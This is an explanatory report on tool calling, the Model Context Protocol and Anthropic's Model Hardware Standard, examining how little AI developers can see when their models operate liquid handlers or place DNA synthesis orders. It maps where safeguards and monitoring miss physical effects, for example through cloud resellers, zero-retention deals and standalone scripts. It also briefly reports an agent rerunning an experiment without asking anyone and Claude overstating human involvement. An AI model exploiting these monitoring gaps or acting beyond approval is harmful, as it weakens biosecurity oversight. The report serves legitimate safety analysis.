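# Open tool protocols and what AI developers know about the laboratory equipment their models control

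## How a language model uses tools it did not come with

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up the weather, send an email or switch on a machine. It does these things through tools, which are separate programs that run when the model outputs a request for them. The companies that train models and serve them to others, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ("developers" in this report), build some tools themselves. Their customers can attach any others they like, and since late 2024 an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has made this easy.

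A developer may not know what its own model is operating. The same kind of message can fetch a weather forecast, start a laboratory robot or order synthetic DNA from a supplier. Developers try to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but their safeguards work largely on the text of users' requests and the model's answers. If that text does not reveal what a tool physically does, the developer lacks what this report calls visibility, and may be unable to tell a school experiment from a dangerous one. The gap starts with the simple mechanics of a tool call.

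### One call, step by step

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for customers who build software on its models, divides a call into five steps and uses a weather lookup as an example. Suppose a customer runs a travel website with a chat assistant, and a visitor asks about the weather in Paris.

1. The customer's software sends the developer the question together with a list of tools. Each entry in the list is a tool definition: a name (`get_weather`), a plain-language description of what the tool is for, and a list of the inputs it takes, here a location and the units for the temperature.
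2. The model produces a tool call instead of a sentence for the visitor. It is a short piece of structured text, roughly `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}`, with an identifier attached.
3. The customer's software reads the call and runs whatever code the customer has filed under that name. The code might query a weather service or read a thermometer on the roof.
4. The software sends the result, say 25 degrees, back to the developer along with the earlier conversation.
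5. The model produces a sentence for the visitor, or another tool call if the task needs one.

The model never runs anything. It only produces text, and a tool call has no effect unless software acts on it. OpenAI tells customers who receive a tool call, "you must execute it and return the result". The developer's computers handle the second and fifth steps but need not be involved in the third. Developers host some tools, such as web search, but code that a customer writes runs wherever the customer puts it, which may be a rented server, an office laptop or the computer beside a laboratory bench.

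The model has little information when it selects a tool. OpenAI's system inserts the tool definitions into the model's instructions, where they take up space and cost money like any other input text, but the code behind them stays with the customer. OpenAI's own sample program shows, probably unintentionally, that a tool's description may not match what its code does. The program defines a tool described as giving today's horoscope, but the function returns the same prediction about befriending a baby otter every day for every star sign, and nothing in the exchange would have revealed this.

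Good engineering practice can leave the AI developer with less information about what a tool call does. OpenAI advises customers to write definitions that an intern could follow without asking questions, which favours full descriptions. But it also advises them not to make the model fill in values that their software already has. If the software knows which order a shopper wants refunded, the refund tool should take no inputs, and the customer's code should add the order number afterwards. Functions that always run one after the other should be combined into one. These practices make the model more reliable, but they also mean that even an honest customer may send the developer tool calls that contain little information about what happens next.

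Other tools have vague definitions because they can do almost anything. The effect of a general-purpose tool, such as a code runner, a command line or a web browser, depends on what the model writes into each call. A code runner's definition, for example, may amount to "runs Python code".

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Function calling leaves the customer to write the code that joins each application to each tool. When Anthropic launched MCP on 25 November 2024, it gave this as the reason for a standard, writing in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Ten applications and fifty tools need up to 500 separate pieces of joining code. With a common standard, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of sixty implementations.

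MCP has two main roles. The host is the application that holds the conversation with the model and passes on its tool calls. The server is the program that offers tools to a host and carries out the calls. Inside the host, a small component called a client maintains the link to each server. In MCP, "server" means the program rather than the machine it runs on, so a server can be remote or local. The protocol's own overview gives an example of each. The code editor Visual Studio Code connects to a remote server that belongs to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and runs on Sentry's platform. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, starts a local server that reads the user's files and runs on the same machine as the application.

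The host communicates with each server mainly through two requests, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. It sends `tools/list` to get the server's tool definitions, then gives the definitions from all its servers to the model. When the model produces a call, the host finds the server that offers the named tool and sends it a `tools/call` request with the inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host passes to the model. MCP therefore standardises the exchange between the customer's application and the tool, while the application and model still use function calling much as before.

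Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows somewhat more information in a tool definition than OpenAI's format does. Besides a name, description and inputs, a definition can include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. Annotations are optional labels describing how the tool behaves, and a host must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. OpenAI's function definition has no matching fields for these additions, so the host may well not pass them on to the model.

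A tool's name is also not a reliable way to identify it. Names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the servers themselves may have the same name. The list of tools can also change, and a server can notify hosts when it does.

The specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release its successor on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap of Model Context Protocol (2026). In earlier revisions, each connection began with a handshake in which the host and server exchanged names and versions, and they could then open a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session, so each request is now independent of the others. Hosts "should" identify themselves in each request and servers in each result, but in technical standards "should" is weaker than "must".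 To link one call to the next, a server returns a label, such as a shopping basket number, and the model repeats it in later calls.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) also states that a server should receive only the context it needs and that the full conversation history stays with the host. A weather server receives "Paris" but not the fact that the user is planning a funeral. This protects privacy, but it also splits up the information needed to judge an action. The host has the conversation, which may reveal the action's purpose, while the effect occurs on the server's side, and only the customer is well placed to know both.

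Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and hosts should show which tools the model has available. That person is the customer or one of the customer's users, so this check guards against a model doing something its user did not want, but it gives the developer no information about a user who wants the action. Model Context Protocol states in a draft of the specification that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so the check also depends on whoever builds the host.

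### Who governs the standard

Anthropic created MCP but no longer controls it alone. According to the December announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025), the company donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides budgets and which new projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, make the final decisions, and a wider group of core maintainers steers the specification. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

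In practice, large companies employ many of these individuals. The four maintainers at a public discussion in April came from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Developers therefore have staff involved in writing the specification. A developer that wanted every tool with physical effects to be labelled as such would still have to get the maintainers to accept a proposal, and a new field in the specification would not oblige anyone to fill it in truthfully.

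The maintainers govern a document and some shared code, but they do not license servers, so anyone can write and run one without telling the project. This is a deliberate attraction, and the first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build. In the December announcement, the project counted 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits, which provide ready-made code for building hosts and servers. By July, the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads across the main kits at close to half a billion a month. The growth is clear, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and a count of known servers will miss the one that a graduate student wrote for an instrument in a nearby lab.

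### Who has decided which tools a model can use

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. They were its first widely available scheme for outside tools, and they gave the company a good deal of control. To offer a plugin, a business put a service on the web and published a machine-readable description of it. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store, and users switched on the ones they wanted. OpenAI's systems also sent the requests to the listed services, so the company at least had the web address of each service its model called.

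Function calling followed in June 2023 for customers who use the models through their own software, and other developers soon had equivalents. The customer alone decided which tools the model could use, with no store or listing, and the customer's software ran them.

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. Builders could add "actions" to a GPT by supplying a description of a web service, much as plugin authors had. They chose the service themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's store, and they could keep a GPT private. OpenAI's systems still sent the requests. The company retired plugins in the spring of 2024.

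MCP gave ordinary users of a desktop application much of the freedom to choose tools that programmers already had. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described the first working version at launch, in which users could configure Claude Desktop to start additional servers of their choice as processes on their own computers. Developers have since built directories of connectors, which are servers packaged for use in the developers' own applications, and they vet what they list. Various registries catalogue servers more widely. Customers can choose whether to use these directories and registries.

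Function calling had already let customers decide which tools a model could reach seventeen months before MCP, so MCP did not cause developers to lose that control. MCP made it easier for customers to connect the tools they chose, and it let a server written by one person work in other people's applications.

### Liquid handlers and synthesis orders

A liquid handler is a laboratory robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, which a person would otherwise do with a hand-held pipette. A scientist gives it a list of steps, such as drawing 50 microlitres from one tube and releasing them into another. The robot works by position, so it will run the same steps on food colouring or any other liquid in the tube.

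A synthesis order is a request to a commercial supplier to make a specific piece of DNA or RNA. The buyer submits the sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier ships the finished molecule. A teaching laboratory might order the gene for green fluorescent protein, which makes bacteria glow under ultraviolet light.

Either can become a tool in the same way as the weather lookup. The definition for a liquid handler might have one input, the name of a saved list of steps, and the one for an order might have two, a string of letters and a delivery address.

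## Laboratory equipment and suppliers that models can already reach

Language models were operating liquid handlers before MCP existed. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist in *Nature*, a system that used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and run them on a small pipetting robot. Connections to laboratory equipment now come from volunteers, research groups, software companies and, since August 2026, an AI developer.

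### Servers written by volunteers

Opentrons makes two liquid handlers, the OT-2 and the Flex, that accept commands over a laboratory's own network. A volunteer has written an MCP server with 14 tools for them, according to *Opentrons MCP Server*, its entry in Glama's public directory. The project is informal and gives no licence terms.

Four of the tools search the documentation for the robots' programming interface. Most of the others operate a robot or check on it. `upload_protocol` copies a protocol (a file of instructions for the robot) from the user's computer to the robot. `create_run` sets up a run of that protocol, and `control_run` can play, pause, stop or resume it. Simpler tools switch the robot's lights on and off or return its moving parts to their starting position.

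Suppose a teacher has saved a protocol that dilutes blue food colouring and asks Claude Desktop to run it. The model needs three tool calls. The first contains the robot's network address and the file's location, the second contains the protocol's identification number, and the third contains a run number and the word "play". Anthropic could learn that Claude had started an Opentrons robot, because the upload tool's description names the maker, but not what the robot did unless the model had also written or read the file. The tool definitions add little else. Glama criticises the `create_run` definition for not making clear whether the robot starts moving at once, and the server supplies no annotations.

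PyLabRobot is a free programming library for controlling laboratory instruments from different manufacturers. Glama's *plr-mcp* describes a server that turns the library into tools for small steps. One tool picks up pipette tips, another draws up a volume of liquid, another dispenses it, and `transfer` does the whole sequence. Other tools operate a plate reader, which measures light from samples, a thermocycler, which heats and cools them in cycles, and a heater-shaker. Glama's inspection found ten tools, but the author's table lists 13, including one that runs an existing script for copying DNA. The server simulates the instruments unless the user changes a setting. Only its liquid-handling tools come with working connections to real machines, which are made by Hamilton, Opentrons and Tecan.

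A developer would see more of the procedure through this server than through the Opentrons one. A call might move 100 microlitres from well A1 of a plate to well A2, and a series of such calls would give the developer a full record of the robot's movements, but not the identity of the liquids. The author also annotates every tool, marking those that can move equipment as "destructive" so that a host can warn its user before running them.

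Some volunteers want the model to design the experiment as well. Nygmet, in *OpenLabAI*, recalls being the only automation engineer for 30 scientists who were waiting for robot methods, and offers servers for the OT-2, Beckman's Biomek robots and Cellario, software that coordinates groups of instruments. A scientist describes a task in plain English, such as cleaning up DNA samples with magnetic beads, and Claude works out the steps and volumes. The Biomek server produces a file for the robot instead of controlling it live. The AI developer receives both the scientist's description and the complete plan, so it may learn more from a connection that only produces a file than from one that starts a finished protocol.

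Opentrons also has an MCP server under its own name, which writes protocols and answers questions but has no apparent way to start a run. A laboratory server isn't always necessary. Scripps AI Enablement's *Opentrons (Claude Skill)* describes a package of instructions and example code, called a skill, that helps Claude write Opentrons protocols. Claude uses the skill through the command line and Python on the user's computer. The skill's text mentions Opentrons, but the tool definition only needs to describe a command line.

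### Research systems

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. *Interoperable Natural Language Interfaces for Self-Driving Labs via Model Context Protocol*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, connects MCP to the software that coordinates the instruments in such a laboratory. A user can type a request for a single instrument operation or a whole loop of experiments. In one demonstration, the system optimised the accuracy of liquid handling. In another, it ran a synthesis while computer vision monitored progress. This was synthesis for materials research, not DNA synthesis.

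Anyone can install a comparable server for IvoryOS, a control program for self-driving laboratories. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind IvoryOS* credits support from the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia and the company Telescope Innovations. The server has 15 tools, including one that returns an outline of the laboratory's setup and another, `execute-task`, that calls any function the laboratory's programmers have made available. To understand what a call does, an AI developer would therefore depend on those programmers having chosen informative names, such as `dispense_dye` rather than `step_4`.

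Another IvoryOS tool starts a "campaign", in which an optimiser picks the settings for each round of experiments. One tool call can lead to dozens of experiments without the model being involved again. The documentation advises users to give standing permission only to tools that retrieve information, and to individually approve each call that triggers a physical action.

*NIMO Controller* (2026) describes a design that puts all of a self-driving laboratory's functions behind MCP servers, so that programmers can develop each component separately and in any programming language. An AI agent can draft a workflow from a plain-language request, and the control software then runs it. In a laboratory built this way, much of the MCP traffic can pass between the laboratory's own programs without reaching a language model or the company that made it.

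Laboratory tools remain a minority even on platforms for scientists. The Decoder's *Science Context Protocol aims to let AI agents collaborate across labs* reports that 7.7 percent of the more than 1,600 tools on one such platform handle laboratory operations.

All of these systems can work with a model on a developer's servers, but some research facilities prohibit that. Partly because of such rules, dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, connected instruments to local models, which run on computers the laboratory controls. They also wanted to stop models from sending physically unreasonable values to an instrument. With a local model, the tool calls can stay in the building. The company that trained the model and released it for download learns nothing about them, and changing MCP would not by itself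 change that.

### Laboratory software companies

Many laboratories keep their experiment notes, sample lists and freezer inventories in commercial software. Two companies that sell this software launched MCP servers in spring 2026, and both servers mainly give models access to records.

Scispot (2026) announced a server with 27 tools that let a model search and update data tables, read and write notebook entries, locate samples, and retrieve images. Each action is subject to the requesting user's permissions and goes into the same audit log as manual work. A laboratory can also require a person to approve sensitive changes. Scispot advertises more than 250 instrument connections for its wider platform, but describes none of the 27 tools as operating a machine.

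Benchling (2026), which has more than 1,300 companies as customers, lets outside models query the data those companies store with it. Benchling's own AI agents search the records and return an answer, so a scientist using Claude might get a summary of an antibody project without Claude receiving every document behind it. Benchling also sells connections that bring outside sources, such as scientific literature, into its software. One of these can launch data-analysis jobs, which run on computers rather than laboratory robots.

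A developer can learn from record systems what the robot servers leave out. An entry might name the organism, the purpose of the project and the contents of each well, while a call to a liquid handler gives only positions and volumes. The developer would need both to understand an experiment, but a laboratory might connect the two systems to different models, or leave its records unconnected. A model with access to records can also affect physical work indirectly, for instance if it changes a sample list that a technician then works from.

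### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Connecting laboratory instruments to each other has traditionally required custom software for each type. *LAP* (2026) illustrates this burden with the A-Lab, a facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes new inorganic materials, whose 28 devices of 16 types need hand-written adapters. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification meant to cut the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. MHS began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia.

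The main component of MHS is a standard driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver reduces the device's functions to simple commands. For example, a "read" command might get an incubator's temperature, and a "write" command might set it. Each driver also presents its device in a common format so that an AI agent can find it on the network.

A device's code may not contain everything an agent needs to know, such as the weight of a robotic arm. Users add this information in ordinary language, by writing it themselves or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings can change and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file before operating the device.

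The model can then send commands through MCP, through the command line or by writing a program. Programs suit jobs that are long or that move too fast for the model to consider every step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam through a camera and repeated this until it understood the effects of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

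SiLA, an older standard for laboratory instruments, already lets equipment from different makers communicate. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, says MHS differs in its description of each device, which is intended for a language model to read. The reference file containing this description could be the most useful part of any of these connections for a developer that wants to know what its model is operating. If Claude reads the file, the text passes through Anthropic's systems with the rest of the conversation. The file describes the device but not the liquids in it.

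#### What the pilots did

Several early users connected liquid handlers. The biotechnology company Genentech automated a routine test of how much protein a sample contains, using a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Claude tuned the pipetting speed for water and for a protein solution, and Genentech's specialists considered the results reasonable, according to noze's summary of the partners' written accounts. When bubbles caused problems, Claude retried in the same well, which made more bubbles, until the scientists explained the physical cause.

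Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments that measure a response across a series of dilutions about three times faster than before, using equipment spread over three computers with incompatible interfaces. According to noze, the first plate gave a poor result because the highest concentration was too high, and the agent discarded it and repeated the experiment over a lower range without asking anyone. The researchers also set up six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before anything moved. This small test is encouraging evidence about accidents, but it has little bearing on misuse, since someone who wanted a harmful result would set up the equipment correctly.

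A doctoral student at the University of Washington used an agent to supervise a DNA-copying reaction and stop it at the right moment. He also connected a robotic arm to a liquid handler so the arm could pass plates without collisions. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, used MHS in a project measuring pollution in a California creek.

The amount of information the developer receives varies greatly between such uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes a demonstration in which a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and Claude carried it out on MHS equipment. Anthropic's systems would then have received the whole design. By contrast, the quantum computing company QuEra had Claude develop a script that returns a laser to its exact frequency. In the final test, the script succeeded 695 times out of 700 with no agent involved,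 so there were no tool calls to examine.

#### Other models, open release and misuse

MHS, Anthropic's standard, works with any model, including OpenAI's and open-source ones, according to Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (2026). Anthropic may therefore know nothing about a robot that another company's model operates through MHS. Amazon Web Services is supporting the standard through Strands Robots, a library for connecting agents to machines. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains how agents can use the library to operate several devices at once. Tecan is adding MHS to its Fluent liquid handlers.

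Laboratories must apply to join the preview, so Anthropic at least knows which organisations it has admitted. That will change if it open-sources the standard, as it has promised. It does not appear to have done so yet. noze found no official repository on 29 August, and in September Mint, relaying a report in *Nature*, still described free availability as a plan. Anthropic's announcement also still describes the open release as a future step.

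OpenMHP, a free protocol with similar aims and no connection to Anthropic, already exists, though its makers have so far tried it only on simulators and stand-ins for manufacturers' software. It gives the model the same eleven tools whether a laboratory has two devices or two thousand. This saves space in the model's instructions, but the list of tools does not show which instruments are present. The AI developer would have to find that out from later messages, when the model looks up a particular device.

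Anthropic has so far offered a plan for addressing misuse. It is developing "a physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its policy and enforcement, will build more safety evaluations with its partners, and intends to publish findings from the preview as guidance when it releases the standard. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic would recognise a dangerous experiment on MHS equipment, or what protection would apply when the model comes from another developer. The enforced safety limits can stop an arm from moving too far or a heater from getting too hot, but a harmful procedure may stay within every limit.

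### Suppliers and remote laboratories

A laboratory can also buy materials or work from outside suppliers. Some DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, let customers' software submit sequences and place orders without a person filling in a web form. A customer with an account could give a model access to such an ordering system by writing a short MCP server. Outsiders, including the suppliers, can't easily tell how many customers have done this, because an order can look the same whether a person or a model prepared it.

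If the model fills in the sequence for green fluorescent protein, the developer receives the full sequence and could identify the protein. OpenAI advises leaving out values that the customer's software already holds, which would favour a tool that takes only the number of a saved design.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a remote laboratory, accepts experiments from customers through a programming interface and runs them on its own robotic equipment. *LAP* describes it as a closed system, in which an outside agent cannot find an individual instrument and give it a task. A customer might still have a model prepare an experiment and submit it through the customer's account. Emerald would then know which machines ran and what the customer had asked them to do, while the model's developer would know only what appeared in the conversation and the tool call.

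### What still needs a person

Someone has to load a liquid handler with liquids, plates and pipette tips because it cannot fetch them itself, which limits what a model can do alone. In the instructions for the Opentrons server, the volunteer also tells users to check that the required equipment is attached before a run. The person who fills the tubes knows what they contain, but the model generally has to rely on what that person tells it.

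Much laboratory equipment cannot accept commands from software. Joshi, Doloi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*, list micropipettes, hot plates, syringe pumps and centrifuges among the instruments that are often hard to automate. MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, and Anthropic is asking manufacturers to build one in.

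Equipment without a programming interface can still be part of a model's procedure. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon included a plate reader that had only an on-screen control panel, and building all their drivers and coordinating software took about eight hours. OpenMHP has a setting for instruments that a person operates by hand, so an agent's procedure can include a centrifuge that has only a dial.

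Connecting a model to an instrument is easier than giving it skill with physical materials, and an experiment may still depend on someone who knows how a liquid behaves. According to Mint, Cristian Ponce, Tetsuwan's chief executive, told *Nature* that a pipetting robot needs very specific programming for the thickness of the liquid, the speed of drawing it up and the position of the pipette. QuEra found that Claude could not diagnose failures in the laser's physical hardware.

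## What reaches the developer and what does not

When a model starts a liquid handler, its developer may learn only that a tool ran, or it may learn the instrument, the liquid and the reason for the experiment. Visibility is therefore a matter of degree, like a ladder with seven rungs:

1. the tool definition
2. the inputs of a particular call, such as a volume or a file name
3. the result that the tool returns, such as a measurement or the word "done"
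4. the code behind the tool
5. the device, if any, that the code controls
6. the material in the device
7. the purpose of the work

The tool's definition and inputs always pass through the computers that run the model, because the model reads the definition and writes the inputs. The result usually does too, since the model needs it to continue. But Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)*, a guide from 2025, describes sending the result back as optional. If starting a robot is the model's last task, the customer's software can stop without returning the result, and the developer never learns whether the robot moved.

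The code for laboratory tools usually does not reach the developer, because the tools almost always run in the customer's application (Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* calls these "client tools") or on a separate MCP server.

A tool call has no standard field for the device, the material or the purpose. The developer learns about them only if someone mentions them in the tool's definition, the inputs, the result or the surrounding conversation, and it has to trust that the text is accurate. It can also learn the purpose without knowing the device or the material. For example, a student who types "help me with my food-colouring practical" reveals the purpose before any tool runs.

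### One call, three physical outcomes

The plr-mcp server, which connects models to instruments through the PyLabRobot library, has a `transfer` tool that requires a source well, a destination well and a volume. Suppose three people each ask Claude to move 100 microlitres, about two drops, from well A1 to well A2. A student is trying the server on a laptop with no robot attached. A teacher has a Hamilton STAR liquid handler with blue food dye in A1. A technician has the same kind of robot, but A1 holds a sample that a colleague has labelled only with a number.

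| | Student | Teacher | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | `transfer` | `transfer` | `transfer` |
| Inputs | A1, A2, 100 | A1, A2, 100 | A1, A2, 100 |
| Result | Success, marked as simulated | Success | Success |
| Code | plr-mcp on its default setting | plr-mcp set to `star` | plr-mcp set to `star` |
| Device | None | Hamilton STAR | Hamilton STAR |
| Material | None | Food dye | Unknown |
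| Purpose | Learning the software | Class demonstration | Known only to the colleague |

The student and the teacher run the same program. Their setups can differ by a single setting on their computers, `PLR_MCP_BACKEND=star`. The server reads this setting when it starts, and the tool call does not include it.

This server gives the developer some help. According to Glama, every result includes a field showing whether the instrument was simulated, so that a model does not mistake invented numbers for measurements. The real STAR also cannot handle liquid until a separate setup call has moved its arm to the starting position. A developer that examined the whole session could probably tell the student from the teacher. But MCP does not require a server to report any of this. If a server returned only "done", the definition, inputs and success message would be identical in all three cases.

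Even this server gives the developer no way to tell the teacher from the technician, because none of its liquid-handling tools has an input for the liquid's name. A later plate reader call might return a measurement consistent with blue dye, but other liquids absorb the same light. The technician does not know what the sample is either. In that case, the sample's identity is missing from the laboratory's computers as well as the developer's, and improving the protocol would not supply it.

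### How the route to the model affects visibility

Information that passes through a developer's computers is useful only if something checks it. Developers run classifiers, which are automated programs that look for signs of misuse, on requests and answers as they pass through. Someone also has to keep a copy if staff are to investigate or find a pattern that develops over several days. How the customer reaches the model affects both the checking and the keeping of copies.

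#### The developer's own application

A developer has the most information when customers use its own application, because it built the host. When users connect Claude's applications to outside services, Anthropic logs the inputs and responses of tool calls, so it has the first three rungs, along with the associated conversation and account. To connect to a remote server, it also needs the server's web address. It does not have the server's code, and it warns users that custom connectors, which they add themselves, are unverified third-party services.

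When a server is local, Claude Desktop starts its program on the user's computer, so the application could in principle report the program's name and settings to Anthropic, including the setting that distinguishes the student from the teacher. Anthropic would then be collecting information about users' computers that the users had not put into the conversation.

#### The programming interface

Most businesses build their own software and connect it to the model through the developer's programming interface, or API. The developer receives whatever that software sends. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the output of its classifiers.

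The developer has less direct contact with the user here. A scientist might explain an experiment to a colleague or enter it in a laboratory database, while the customer's software sends the model only the next step. Requests also arrive separately, and Anthropic cannot reliably group those from its API into sessions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers have the developer's systems contact a remote MCP server for them. The developer then at least knows which server its model is calling, though OpenAI treats the server as a third-party service with its own data retention rules.

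#### Cloud resellers

Cloud companies also sell access to other companies' models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Amazon Bedrock, where it runs a copy of the model in accounts that the model's developer cannot enter. Developers therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the answers customers receive, according to AWS's *Data protection*. If the teacher used Claude through Bedrock, nobody at Anthropic could read even the tool definition.

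AWS, rather than the developer, has access to the prompts and answers, but how much it keeps depends on the model. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or answers, whatever setting the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, according to its *Data retention*. AWS can question a customer it suspects of misuse and suspend access. The outcome then depends on how well AWS, which did not train the model, can recognise a dangerous experiment.

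Small differences between products affect what reaches the developer. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate service, and Anthropic handles data retained there as it does for direct customers.

#### Agreements not to keep data

Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the developer will not store their prompts or the model's answers once it has replied. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes. Anthropic makes an exception for misuse and may keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI has to approve customers for its version, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

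Anthropic's zero-retention agreement covers ordinary function calling and a command line that runs on the customer's own machine. It excludes code that runs on Anthropic's computers and the feature that lets Anthropic's systems contact an MCP server directly, because Anthropic has to store some data to run them. This privacy rule is sensible, but as a side effect it gives a laboratory that wants zero retention a reason to connect to its tools itself, in which case Anthropic does not receive the server's address.

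A laboratory's location can also limit what the developer sees. A European laboratory that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must have one of several special arrangements, and most of them limit what OpenAI logs or what its staff can read.

### When the model's own code runs the instrument

A general-purpose tool can give the developer either more or less information than a dedicated one. Suppose the teacher gives Claude a command line instead of plr-mcp. The tool definition contains no reference to laboratories. But if Claude writes a short Python program to move the dye, the program has to load PyLabRobot and connect to a Hamilton STAR, so the call includes the make of the robot. With plr-mcp, the make was in a setting and not in the call.

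If the teacher already has a program and asks Claude to run it, the call may be just `python demo.py`. The developer sees a file name and perhaps a line of output. A dedicated tool can work the same way. The plr-mcp tool for copying DNA runs a script the laboratory has already written, and the volumes and layout stay in the laboratory's files.

These arrangements are common enough to matter. When Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, it noted that many programmers already use Claude Code, its coding application, to work with individual pieces of equipment. A classifier that checked only for tool definitions mentioning robots would miss these uses, though it would catch some if it also checked the code the model writes.

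A script that runs later without the model is even harder for the developer to track. Suppose Claude helps the teacher write a program that dilutes dye across a plate. The developer has the program's full text and perhaps the reason for it. The teacher runs it every week for a year, and a colleague borrows it for a different liquid. These runs produce no tool calls, as with the laser script that QuEra tested. By the time a run caused concern, the developer's ordinary logs of the original conversation might be gone.

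The developer cannot monitor later runs of the script, so it has to judge the script when the model writes it. Developers judge written instructions for a person at the bench in the same way, and had to do so before models could call tools. But a script can run faster and more often than a person can follow instructions, and someone may use it for a purpose that was never mentioned to the model.

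### Anthropic's study of its own tool traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a developer can infer from tool calls. Researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API and had Claude read each one in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the model seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

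One cluster involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Its average risk score was 4.8, among the highest of the examples Anthropic published and above the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. Its autonomy score was only 2.9, so the model seemed to be following fairly explicit instructions. The context evidently revealed both the setting and the material, but the sodium may have been in a real laboratory, a simulation or a test of the model's judgement. The researchers warn that actions in the sample may have been simulated. They could not tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and they believe many of the most alarming calls were security tests.

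Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures are a weak guide to laboratory work. Mixing two liquids is irreversible, but Anthropic cannot tell from a call to move 100 microlitres between wells whether the liquids are real. Claude also tended to report human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper limits.

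The study has other limits that matter for rare and dangerous uses:

- The researchers studied each call separately, because they could not link API requests into sessions.
- They could not see the rest of a customer's system, such as a person who approves an action after the model has requested it.
- Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data to check Claude's classifications.
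- Their software dropped clusters that came from too few customers, so an activity in only one or two laboratories would not appear.

Some of these limits come from the study's design, since Anthropic's systems for enforcing its rules can examine individual accounts, and its staff can read flagged content under controlled conditions. But a better research method would not by itself reveal what happens on a customer's equipment. Anthropic has fuller records of Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish, and it later used about 400,000 of those sessions to study how people direct coding agents. Those records cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

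### Why a developer's safeguards can miss a dangerous action

The concern about visibility rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The danger of a laboratory action depends on its physical effect.
2. A developer's safeguards act on the information that reaches the developer.
3. That information often does not establish the physical effect.

It follows that the safeguards can miss a dangerous action even when they work exactly as designed.

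The first premise is true of actions, since a robot makes the same movement with dye as with a hazardous sample. But a model can also do harm by explaining a dangerous technique, and the developer can see that risk in the text. The argument therefore applies only to the part of the risk from AI in biology that comes from carrying out experiments.

The second premise needs a small qualification. Developers can check who their customers are before giving them access to a model, which makes an unseen action more likely to be harmless, but they still don't know what the action was.

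The word "often" in the third premise is the least certain part of the argument. The `transfer` example shows how a call's physical effect can be invisible to the developer, and Anthropic's study shows that a developer with a million calls could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Neither measures how many laboratory calls are ambiguous, so the argument establishes that safeguards can fail in this way but not how often they do.

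The same lack of information can hurt honest users. A classifier cannot confirm that an ambiguous procedure is a school practical, so a cautious developer may block it.

#### Conversation usually reveals the purpose

Someone who wants help with an experiment has good reason to describe it, because the model can then help more. The Genentech scientist who sent Claude a PDF disclosed the whole design. In Anthropic's study, too, the conversation contained much of the information missing from the tool call. The objection is probably right for honest users, so a developer can learn a great deal without any change to MCP.

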